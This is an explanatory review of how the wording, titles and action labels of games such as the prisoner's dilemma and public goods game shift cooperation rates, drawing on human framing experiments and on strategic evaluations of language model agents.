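# How framing and labelling distort strategic behaviour evaluations of language model agents

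## Games, frames and what an evaluation is meant to measure

A strategic evaluation uses an AI model's choices in games or game-like scenarios to infer how it behaves towards other agents. The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a reply. The evaluator describes a situation with two or more players, states what each player receives for each combination of choices, asks the model to choose, and repeats the request many times. The model's cooperation rate is the share of its decisions in which it picks the cooperative action.

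The model receives the game only as text, so every such test has a frame, meaning the wording that presents the game, including its name, its story and its terms for players and actions. Experiments suggested as early as the 1960s that framing can change people's choices, and language models also choose differently when the wording changes but the payoffs stay the same. A cooperation rate therefore needs careful interpretation before anyone treats it as a fact about a model.

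### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Evaluators most often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the left number is the row player's payoff and the right number is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

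If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns more points either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for the column player. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

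The order of the payoffs matters more than their particular values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). To follow the argument for defecting, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, not what the other player will do.

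In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the arrests and prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of Stanford psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the game as a trade of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each must decide whether to hand over their own. Both players rank the outcomes in the same order as in the prison version.

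Four other games recur in this research:

- In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together while either can catch a hare alone, so each does best to do whatever the other does.
- In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves.
- In a public goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally, so that the group gains from each contribution and the contributor loses.
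- In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division.

### When two descriptions give the same game

Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent if they give the same players the same options and payoffs once someone has translated the names. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, state this formally. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoff functions of the original game, and u′₁ and u′₂ those of the reworded one. The two versions are payoff-equivalent if there are one-to-one maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, from each player's old action names to the new ones, such that

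u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

for both players i and every pair of actions (a₁, a₂). For a game with two actions each, that means checking eight numbers. The maps also tell the evaluator how to score an answer, since they fix which of the new actions counts as cooperating.

Here is the table above in three forms. Each one then lists the four outcomes, with payoffs of 3 and 3, 0 and 5, 5 and 0, and 1 and 1.

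| Presentation | Opening words | Cooperative action | Defecting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare payoff table | "Choose A or B." | A | B |
| Community Game | "This is the Community Game. Choose A or B." | A | B |
| Business meeting | "You run a firm and are meeting the head of its only rival. Hold your price or cut it." | Hold | Cut |

The maps from the bare table to the Community Game keep every action name, because only the title changes. The maps to the business meeting send A to "hold" and B to "cut". Standard game theory predicts the same play in all three versions. A lemma in *Strong isomorphism in Marinatto-Weber type quantum games* (2017) states the general result that a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium of one game exactly when its translation is a Nash equilibrium of the other.

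Payoff-equivalence is a stricter condition than being the same type of game. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) distinguishes games that differ only in their labels from games that merely share a ranking of outcomes. A table with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 is a prisoner's dilemma too, but defecting on a cooperator gains only 1 point there, while mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 8. A model might well cooperate more often in that game because of the payoffs, so the evaluator would learn nothing about the effect of wording. To isolate the effect of framing, a test has to keep the payoffs fixed as well as their order.

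### What wording can change

The smallest change is to rename the game. In the best-known human experiments, players who heard a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" cooperated more than players who heard it called the "Wall Street Game". The actions can also be renamed, since "cooperate" and "defect" carry a judgement that "A" and "B" do not. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2010) uses the term "label framing" for alternative wordings that leave both the material incentives and the starting point unchanged. Laboratories have usually tried to avoid such cues by presenting games abstractly, as choices between neutrally labelled strategies, which *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes as common practice.

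Gain and loss terms work differently because they change the starting point. Dufwenberg and colleagues call this valence framing and illustrate it with the public goods game. Three players hold 20 units each, and the organiser multiplies whatever reaches the common pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so each unit in the pot returns half a unit to every player. The experimenter can hand out the units and ask how much each player will give, or put all 60 in the pot and ask how much each will take. Giving 8 units has the same monetary result as leaving 8 in the pot. The prisoner's dilemma can be reframed in the same way. Players who are told that they start with 5 points and stand to lose 0, 2, 4 or 5 of them face the same payoffs as in the original table.

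People give less in a dictator game when they may also take money from the other player. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites this finding as a sign of how sensitive these games are to design details. But the finding does not show a framing effect in the sense used here, because no one-to-one map connects the game with the extra option to the game without it.

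Option order is easy to overlook. Every payoff table and prompt has to list one action first, and the order doesn't change the formal game. But a model that tends to pick the first option will look cooperative or selfish depending on which action the evaluator listed first.

That leaves the story, which may change all of these at once.

In some games, even a player who cares only about points has good reason to pay attention to labels. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe two stag hunts with identical payoffs, "let's-get-7" and "let's-get-9". Both players get 9 if both choose a, and 7 if both choose b. If their choices differ, the player who chose a gets nothing and the other gets 8. Someone who hears "let's get 7" may expect the other player to choose b, which makes b their own best choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria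 That Respect Them*. Two strangers each name a colour. They earn 12 points each if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 each if they match on red, and nothing otherwise. If none of the 12-point colours stands out, picking among them at random earns 4 points on average, so red is the better choice. If a label made yellow stand out, both players could choose it and earn 2 points more than they would with red.

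In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defection earns more points whatever the other player does, so a title that changes only a player's forecast of the other's move should not change the choice of someone who wants only points. If the title does change the choice, something besides the stated points is influencing the player, and experimenters have had to test separately whether names change what players expect or what they want.

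### What a story adds

Stories usually add facts that the payoff table does not contain. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare a meeting between chief executives with a conversation between friends who want a compromise. The payoffs match, but a friend's welfare and good opinion normally matter to a player, and the points do not include them. The other player's identity can matter even to a player without these concerns. If the opponent is an exact replica, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation at 3 points and mutual defection at 1, and some philosophers conclude that one should cooperate. Others answer that one's own choice still cannot cause the replica's, so defection remains the better move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed defenders. The dispute is relevant to language models because evaluators often pair a model with a copy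 of itself.

A story can also affect third parties whom the payoff table leaves out. In the business meeting above, "cooperation" means that two rivals keep prices up at their customers' expense, but the table has no payoffs for the customers. A model that cuts its price may be doing so to get the 5 points or to avoid joining a cartel, and both count as defection in the cooperation rate.

So two situations with equal stated payoffs may not be equivalent. The formal definition compares only the stated payoffs, so it guarantees equal incentives only if they cover everything that bears on the choice. An evaluator can fix the payoffs, but the evaluation is partly meant to test whether a model's output responds to anything else.

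### From choices to claims about safety

Safety researchers are interested in such games because ordinary testing mostly examines one model at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses the implications for safety research under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that agents that are each well-intentioned and competent can still produce disastrous outcomes together, through conflict or failed coordination. Human societies have treaties, contracts and regulators to limit such outcomes, but AI agents mostly act without them. For *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that concerned multi-agent systems.

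Games can fill the gap compactly because each isolates one kind of strategic problem. Cobben and colleagues match the prisoner's dilemma to races for capability, chicken to brinkmanship and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, the speaker is a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. A reader would naturally see Claude's answer as the safer one.

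The evaluator observes a model's choices in a game, summarises them as a rate, treats the rate as a sign of a disposition, and expects that disposition to affect how the model acts for real users. Any of these steps can fail. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected throughout in one-shot social dilemmas, and they present this as a safety concern. But they also describe their agents as instructed to have selfish goals, and defection is the correct choice for such an agent in a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperation rate of zero could therefore be evidence of a worrying disposition or of a model that follows instructions and understands the payoffs.

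A high rate is no easier to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It notes that when copies of one model fill every seat, an agent that weighs the stakes can produce the same record as one that follows a fixed rule. Scripted partners helped to distinguish the two. When those partners behaved so that every contribution was a loss, no model switched to contributing nothing, and two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. This behaviour looks more like a default than a judgement about the game, although the groups of copies would have looked perfectly cooperative.

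These inferences depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept to study traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends, among other things, that a benchmark should measure only the target phenomenon.

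A cooperation score must meet two requirements that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) places at the core of the original 1955 account of construct validity. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same property to agree. Payoff-equivalent versions of a single game are about as similar as two measures can be, so agreement between them is a modest requirement, unless the wording adds new facts of the kind described above. Discriminant validity requires that the score not track other properties, such as a preference for the letter A or a tendency to endorse the word "cooperate".

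Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues quantify the first demand with a robustness score, R = 1 − D/log 2, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the model's distributions of choices under two frames. With more than two frames, they use the largest distance. A model that always cooperates under one frame and never under the other scores 0, and one that behaves identically under both scores 1. A fall from 80% to 40% cooperation still gives an R of about 0.88, so the plain difference between the two rates is worth reporting too. A perfect score doesn't imply skill, since a model that ignored the payoffs and always defected would get one. The benchmark therefore keeps robustness separate from strategic competence. An evaluator has to show both that the score stays the same when only the wording changes and that it moves when the incentives change.

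Agents' scores often change when only the wording of a game changes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes agents that played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with instructions written in standard game-theoretic language, moral language or the language of risk. The payoffs and the agents' assigned personas stayed the same, but the wording significantly changed both cooperation and earnings. The most consistent effect was that the moral version raised cooperation. A researcher who ran only that version would have reported a more cooperative model than one who ran only the standard version, and neither would have seen a problem in their own data. This makes it unclear what a score from a single version measures.

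## Experiments that rename a game for human players

Researchers had the same problem with human players long before they had it with language models. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). American students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers varied only its title.

### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

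Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of study notes on the paper, describes the design. Forty-eight male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds of either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In Israel, air force trainees played five rounds of either the "Bursa Game" (*bursa* is Hebrew for stock exchange) or the "Kommuna Game". Dormitory advisers who knew the students predicted which of them would cooperate, and instructors who knew the trainees did the same for them.

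*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) reports that the students cooperated 34.6 percentage points more often under the community title. *Paper* (2012), a reader's blog summary of the study, gives a first-round gap of roughly 30 to 40 points or more in both countries. Cooperation then fell as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher under the community title. The first round is the cleaner measure of the title's effect because in later rounds each player was also reacting to a partner who had seen the same title, so an early difference could sustain itself.

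Players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate or defect in either sample, and the forecasters also underestimated the effect of the game's name. When the researchers pointed out the name change, the forecasters adjusted their predictions by only about 15 to 20 points.

The game's title predicted how the students played, but the opinions of advisers who knew them did not. This is a problem for anyone who uses a game to learn about a player's character. The result doesn't show that character is irrelevant, because the advisers may have judged it poorly, and with 48 students the study could have detected only a large difference between players with the two reputations.

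### A mixed record

Later experiments have not found a consistent effect size. Bernold and colleagues tabulated eleven studies of game names in social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. All eleven used real money.

Seven of the eleven studies compared two loaded names. In the earliest, by Samuels and Ross (1993), players cooperated more than twice as much in the Community Game as in the Wall Street Game. Liberman and colleagues used the same pair. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared "Community" with "Stock Market". Brandts and Schwieren (2009) and Columbus and colleagues (2020) compared "Community" with "Stock Exchange", and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) compared it with "Banker". Eriksson and Strimling (2014) compared "Teamwork" with "Paying Taxes". The other four studies, by Rege and Telle (2004), Dufwenberg and colleagues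 (2011), Engel and Rand (2014) and Tsikas (2018), compared a loaded wording with a control version.

The table below leaves out Samuels and Ross because the review has no exact figure for them. A positive difference means more cooperation under the name on the left. Differences are in percentage points of cooperation for the prisoner's dilemma (PD) and of the available money for the public goods game (PG).

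| Experiment | Game | People | Comparison | Difference | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | PD | 48 | Community / Wall Street | +34.6 | Yes |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | PD | 448 | Community / Stock Market | +18.5 | Yes |
| Columbus and colleagues | PD | 204 | Community / Stock Exchange | +10.7 | Not reported |
| Eriksson and Strimling | PG | 528 | Teamwork / Paying Taxes | +8.7 | Narrowly missed |
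| Brandts and Schwieren | PG | 93 | Community / Stock Exchange | −0.5 | Not reported |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | PD | 52 | Community / Banker | −8.9 | Not reported |
| Rege and Telle | PG | 40 | Community / control | +20.7 | Narrowly missed |
| Engel and Rand | PD | 204 | Contribution / control | Positive, no figure | No |
| Dufwenberg and colleagues | PG | 117 | Community / control | Negative, no figure | No |
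| Tsikas | PG | 95 | Tax Avoidance / control | −2 | No |

Comparisons between two loaded names tend to show an effect, although in two of the six in the table the difference ran slightly in the opposite direction. None of the four comparisons with a control was statistically significant.

Limited statistical power may explain part of this pattern. Suppose "Community" raises cooperation by 10 points and "Wall Street" lowers it by 10. The two titles then differ by 20 points, but each differs from the control by only 10, and an experimenter needs about four times as many people to detect a difference half as large. Null results against a control therefore do not rule out a modest effect. A comparison between two loaded names, however, cannot show which name changed the players' behaviour.

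Sample size also explains some of the spread. With 24 people under each title, one choice per person and cooperation near one half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between titles is about 28 percentage points either way. A study that small can reach significance only if it finds a very large difference, so a significant estimate is likely to be too high. The same calculation for De Haan and Van Veldhuizen's 52 people gives a range from about −36 to +18, which is hardly evidence of a reversal. If half of the 448 people in the study by Ellingsen and colleagues saw each title, the margin is about 9 points. Their estimate of 18.5 points is the best single estimate in the table and about half the size of the famous one.

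Bernold and colleagues note that a game's name seems to matter less in public goods games with several players than in two-person prisoner's dilemmas. But the studies also differ in the names they used, their countries and their group sizes, so the table cannot show why.

### Four names in one experiment

Bernold and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which included a control. In December 2013, 188 people came to a laboratory at ETH Zürich for sessions titled "Game", "Community Game", "Wall Street Game" or "Environment Game". The title appeared on the front page of the instructions and in every heading, and participants had to enter it on the computer before making any decisions.

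Participants played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6. They first chose how much to contribute in a single round, without learning the result. Later they played ten more rounds, each with a new group, and saw the outcome after every round. The table shows the average contributions.

| Title | Single decision | First of ten rounds | All ten rounds |
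|---|---|---|---|
| Game (neutral) | 10.48 | 10.41 | 8.33 |
| Community Game | 11.19 | 11.83 | 11.19 |
| Wall Street Game | 11.48 | 10.46 | 7.44 |
| Environment Game | 11.88 | 10.98 | 9.56 |

The titles made no significant difference to the single decision or to the first of the ten rounds, and differences appeared only as the game was repeated. Contributions in the Wall Street sessions fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 by the last round. Over all ten rounds, the average contribution was significantly higher under the Community title than under the Wall Street title (p = 0.001) or the neutral one (p = 0.008). The Wall Street and neutral averages did not differ significantly, so the Community title seems to account for most of the effect in this experiment.

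On one measure, however, people in the Wall Street sessions were more generous than people in the Community sessions (p = 0.041). For this measure, participants stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group.

The ten-round result is also less secure than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. Each title had only two sessions, and people within a session played one another repeatedly, so a few generous players could have raised everyone's contributions. With two sessions per title, a rank test that counted each session as one observation could not give a p-value below 1/3. The researchers must have treated smaller units, such as individual players, as independent.

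Before the games, participants made 15 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger, which Bernold and colleagues used to score how much weight each person gave to someone else's payoff. The score correlated with the single contribution at 0.64 under "Community" and 0.51 under the neutral title, but at only 0.25 under "Environment" and 0.21 under "Wall Street". Unlike the reputations in the earlier study, this score did predict play, but much better under some titles than others. The correlations are rough, with fewer than 50 people per title, but they raise the possibility that renaming a game changes what its scores measure as well as how high they are.

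Calling a game "Wall Street" can even raise contributions. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2020), in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, used a repeated dilemma in which some players contribute before others. They titled the game either "Wall Street" or "Community", and called the roles either "First Mover" and "Second Mover" or "Leader" and "Follower". Average contributions were significantly higher in the Wall Street Game.

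The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reports two studies and identifies more precisely where the difference occurs. Contributions were significantly lower when the Community title appeared together with the "First Mover" wording, mainly because the players who went first gave less and those who followed gave less in turn. The two versions differ on whether players' beliefs account for the effect. If the pattern is reliable, the effect of a title depends on the other words in the instructions, so the effect of "Community" in one game can't be assumed to hold in a new one.

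### Names for the actions

Players may read a game's title once and forget it, but they see the action names every time they choose. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) reviews earlier work on several kinds of labels and reports two new experiments on action labels.

Mieth and colleagues review a study in which Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007) called a prisoner's dilemma a "trust game" or a "cutthroat game" and compared these versions with a neutral one. Cooperation was significantly higher with the labels, although most participants said they had not paid attention to them. Experimenters therefore can't find out whether a label had an effect by asking people if they noticed it. Mieth and colleagues give the result for the labelled versions together, so it does not settle whether "cutthroat" raised cooperation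 too. In a second experiment, the labels also made people expect more cooperation from others. Zhong and colleagues warned that researchers and participants may have had different games in mind.

Labels can also reduce cooperation. In an early study that Mieth and colleagues cite, participants cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labelled with letters. The researchers suspected that the words helped participants understand the payoffs and therefore see the advantage of defecting. If so, a difference in cooperation between the two kinds of label could reflect comprehension as easily as values.

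In Mieth and colleagues' first experiment, 98 participants played 20 rounds, each against a different partner whose photograph appeared on screen. The options were "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some participants and "A" and "B" for the rest. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 cents, and if both cheated, neither earned anything. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. After each round the participant could pay up to 9 cents to deduct ten times that amount from the partner. A computer controlled the partners and made half of them cooperate, which participants learned only at the end.

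The labels had no detectable effect on cooperation (p = 0.507). But under the moral labels, participants who had cooperated with a cheating partner were more likely to punish that partner, and so were participants who had themselves cheated. Recording only the cooperation rate would have missed this effect.

A second experiment, with 93 participants, changed one rule so that the computer-controlled partners punished anyone who cheated on them, by a random amount between 10 and 90 cents. This time participants cooperated significantly more under the moral labels (p < 0.001). Mieth and colleagues conclude that the labels bring a norm of cooperation to mind, and that the norm affects cooperation when other people enforce it.

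The payoffs suggest another possible reason. In the first experiment, cheating earned an average of 10 cents a round and cooperating earned nothing, because half of the partners cheated. In the second, if every punishment was equally likely, cheating lost an average of 15 cents a round and cooperating still earned nothing. With punishment included, the second game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating paid better than cheating. The label "I cheat" may have helped players see why they were losing money. The experiment cannot separate this kind of learning from respect for a norm.

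Changing a single phrase has also changed people's choices in other games. *Human behaviour through a LENS* reviews several examples from simple choices about money and from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the proposal.

In an ultimatum experiment described in a 2024 review, people turned down low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the money was the same. Capraro and Rand (2018) had people choose between an equal division and a more efficient one, and participants typically chose whichever was described as the "nice thing to do", a label that comes close to an instruction. Calling a harmful act "cooperation" can also encourage it. In another experiment, people who scored high on a personality measure of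 honesty and humility became more willing to accept a bribe when it was described as a "cooperation act".

### The same payoffs in another form

Experimenters usually present the prisoner's dilemma as a table of outcomes and the public goods game as a decision about contributing to a project, but the two can have identical payoffs. In *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games*, Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) tested whether presentation alone changes how people play. They gave 384 Italian university students one version or the other, in groups of two or three, and showed everyone the full payoff table.

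In the prisoner's dilemma version for pairs, students chose between options called o and a, with two options in between. In the public goods version, they had 240 tokens and could invest 0, 80, 160 or 240 of them in a joint project. Either way, a player's points were

240 × (1 − c + 0.9C)

where c is the player's own degree of cooperation, from 0 to 1, and C is the sum for both players. Two full cooperators earned 432 points each and two full defectors 240. A player who defected on a full cooperator earned 456 and left the other with 216.

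Average cooperation was 0.50 in the prisoner's dilemma version and 0.35 in the public goods version (p < 0.0001). Students also expected less cooperation from others in the public goods version. In the first round, pairs cooperated clearly more in the prisoner's dilemma version (0.59 against 0.42), but the difference in groups of three was small and not significant (0.38 against 0.32). Among students who stayed in groups of three for a second round, the difference grew (0.60 against 0.34).

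Buso and colleagues suspect that the tokens counteracted any encouragement to cooperate from the talk of a joint project, because people who start with 240 tokens may feel entitled to them and see a contribution as a loss. The instructions may also have differed in clarity. The published extract from the prisoner's dilemma instructions describes one middle option as one third o and two thirds a, but its payoffs are those of two thirds o and one third a, and the other middle option has the opposite mismatch. If students read the same text, they could have learned the correct payoffs only from the payoff table.

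The dictator game offers much more evidence about starting positions. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions to compare dictators who give money to the recipient with dictators who take it from the recipient. (These games differ from those in the previous section, in which taking is an extra option.) Dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when taking and 27.5% when giving. The standardised difference was 0.26, which is small by convention.

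People kept more when they held the money at the start, which fits the explanation that Buso and colleagues favour. The 8-point gap comes from 39 experiments, so it is also a steadier estimate than any in the table of names. But the gap isn't purely an effect of wording, because who holds the money at the start can affect who has a claim to it. The gap was also larger when participants had earned the money beforehand.

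### Faint cues and local meanings

An experimenter can also suggest cooperation or competition without changing the description of the game. Kay and Ross (2003) primed participants by having them unscramble sentences containing cooperative or competitive words, then gave them a neutral description of a prisoner's dilemma. Those who had seen cooperative words found cooperative names more suitable for the game, expected more cooperation from others and expressed a stronger intention to cooperate. The experiment had only 56 participants across four conditions.

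Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 346 Argentine students and found none of its effects. Students expected 51% of others to cooperate after the cooperative words and 53% after the competitive ones. Their own intentions averaged 2.65 and 2.78 on a five-point scale (p = 0.401). The difference in ratings of cooperative names was the closest to statistical significance, at 10.81 against 9.82 (p = 0.061).

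This failure does not overturn the evidence on titles. A title gives players information about the game they are playing, while a scrambled sentence belongs to a separate task, and Ellingsen and colleagues found an effect of titles in a large sample. But the failure is a reason to be cautious about any small study with a plausible result. Belaus and colleagues suggest that researchers accept such findings too easily when they match common sense, as does the idea that people cooperate more when a game's title includes the word "community".

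The replication also had to deal with translation. Kay and Ross no longer had their original materials, so Belaus and colleagues asked 89 local students which words they associated with cooperation or competition, and asked another 126 to rate how close those associations were. They then chose "Community" and "Group" as the cooperative names for students to rate, and "Battle" and "Confrontation" as the competitive ones. A direct translation of the original words might have changed what the study tested, and the substitutes may have done so too.

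The same uncertainty affects the studies of titles. "Wall Street" may not have meant the same thing to Stanford students in the original experiments as it did to people in Zürich in 2013, five years after a financial crisis, and "Kommuna" has associations in Israel that "Community" lacks in California. A result with one pair of names in one country, whether null or positive, is therefore weak evidence about another pair elsewhere. Bernold and colleagues ran their sessions in English and screened participants for language comprehension. They also had participants enter the session's title, which confirmed that everyone had read it but not what it had suggested to them.

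## Experiments that ask why the name matters: beliefs or preferences

A title such as "Community Game" might raise cooperation by changing what players want, for example by making them care more about the other player's earnings. Or it might change only what they expect the other player to do. In that case the title would be a coordination device, a cue that both players see and can use to settle on the same action.

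Whether a game's title changes players' expectations or their preferences affects what cooperation can show about character. A player can have the same preferences under every title and still cooperate under some and defect under others if titles change only expectations. If titles change preferences, there may be no single disposition for the game to measure.

### A threshold for cooperation

Expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma only to players who care about something besides their own points, because defecting always earns more points. Take the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that a player values mutual cooperation at an extra g points. Let p be the chance, in this player's opinion, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth p(3 + g) on average, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. For g above 1, cooperating is at least as good when

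p ≥ 1/(g − 1)

With g = 3, the threshold is one half, and a game between two such players is a stag hunt. At p = 0.4, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so the player defects. If a friendlier title raises p to 0.6, cooperating is worth 3.6 and defecting 3.4, so the same player cooperates even though its preferences have not changed.

A change in preferences can produce the same switch. If p stays at 0.6 and the title raises g from 2.5 to 3, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half, so the player again goes from defecting to cooperating. An experimenter can't tell from cooperation rates alone which of these happened.

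Experiments can separate beliefs from preferences if the players move in turn. Someone who has already seen the other player cooperate chooses between 3 + g and 5, and cooperates if g is above 2. The forecast p no longer matters, so a title that changes only expectations should have no effect on this player. A title that raises g from 1.5 to 3 would turn defection into cooperation, but one that raises g from 2.5 to 3 would have no visible effect, because the player would cooperate either way. The test therefore detects a change in preferences only if it moves g past 2 for some players.

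### Taking away the partner's choice

The Israeli experiment with the "Kommuna" and "Bursa" titles gave some support to both accounts. Mollerstrom (2013), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports that the air force trainees expected more first-round cooperation in the Kommuna Game, which fits a change in expectations. But trainees who expected cooperation were especially likely to cooperate in the Kommuna Game and not in the Bursa Game. That difference would have pointed to preferences in a one-round game, but this game had five rounds, so it might only reflect different expectations about the later ones.

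Ellingsen and colleagues used one-round games to avoid this problem. Swedish students chose between A and B in a game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 5.

| Version | Decision-makers | Cooperation, Stock Market | Cooperation, Community |
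|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | About 228 | 26.4% | 44.9% |
| Computer chooses for an uninformed partner | About 220 | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Computer chooses for a partner who sees the game and the choice | 137 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Players move in turn | 272 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The title had a clear effect only when both players chose at the same time. The gap in that version was 18.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The margin is that wide because only around half of the 448 people in the first experiment played this version.

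The result with the uninformed partner is harder to interpret than it looks. Participants knew that the computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same title, but not what the rate was. Anyone who expected more cooperation in the Community Game should therefore have expected it from the computer too. The threshold example and the idea that the title makes people more generous both predict that the title would still matter, but it did not.

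Mollerstrom explains the result by assuming that some players are generous only towards people they believe to be generous. When partners choose freely, cooperation is a sign of a generous partner, but a computer's choice is no evidence about the person who gets the money. One such player might value a generous partner's money as much as their own, provided that the partner is not earning more. In Mollerstrom's model, cooperating can be worthwhile for this player if the partner chooses freely and at least half of all players are generous. If a computer chooses for the partner, more than four fifths must be generous. The model fits the data, but Ellingsen and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so participants may simply have expected the computer to choose differently from a person.

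People might also cooperate in the Community Game to look good to their partner. Ellingsen and colleagues tested this by letting the passive partner see the game and the other player's choice, but the game's name still had no detectable effect.

In the version with turns, each player who moved second said how they would reply to cooperation and to defection. Neither reply differed significantly between titles (p = 0.477 and p = 0.305). This is the most direct evidence against a change in preferences, but it isn't very precise. All of these players came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the title had raised cooperation by 13.9 points when both players chose at once. With about 68 replies per title, the margin of error could be as large as 17 points, so the experiment could have missed a 13.9-point effect on replies.

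The timing is also a problem. The students who chose simultaneously played in 2006 and 2007, and those who took turns played in 2009, after the financial crisis. Mollerstrom acknowledges that public criticism of greedy bankers may have changed how students responded to the words "stock market", and calls for a single experiment that compares the two versions directly.

The average effect also hides differences between people. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women were highly sensitive to the social frame in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and men were not. Yet the original Stanford study, which found the largest effect on record, used only men.

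### What players think others expect of them

A game's name can also affect what players think others expect of them. Economists call a forecast of someone's action a first-order belief and a forecast of someone's forecast a second-order belief. In ordinary game theory, a player's satisfaction depends only on what everyone does, but in psychological game theory it can also depend on beliefs, so the theory can account for motives such as guilt.

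Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, illustrate this with a dictator who divides $1,000 and feels guilty about giving less than the recipient expects. The dictator may think the recipient expects half if the experimenter calls the task the "let's split a grand" game, but small change if the experimenter calls it the "German tipping game". The same aversion to guilt could therefore lead the dictator to give very different amounts in the two games, even though the recipient has no move to predict.

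They apply the idea to their three-person public goods game, with 20 tokens per player. Suppose that a player contributes a tokens and believes that the others expect c on average. The player's satisfaction is then

money earned − γ × max(0, c − a)

where γ is the strength of the player's guilt. Each extra token costs half a token and, as long as a is below c, removes γ units of guilt. A player with γ above one half therefore gives exactly what the others seem to expect, and a player with γ below one half gives nothing. If a title lowers c from 10 to 6, the guilt-averse player gives 6 instead of 10.

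In their model, reciprocity, the wish to return kindness with kindness, affects contributions through first-order beliefs. A contribution above 10 tokens counts as kind and one below 10 as unkind. Players who care enough about reciprocity give all 20 tokens if they expect the others to be kind on average, and nothing if they expect the others to be unkind.

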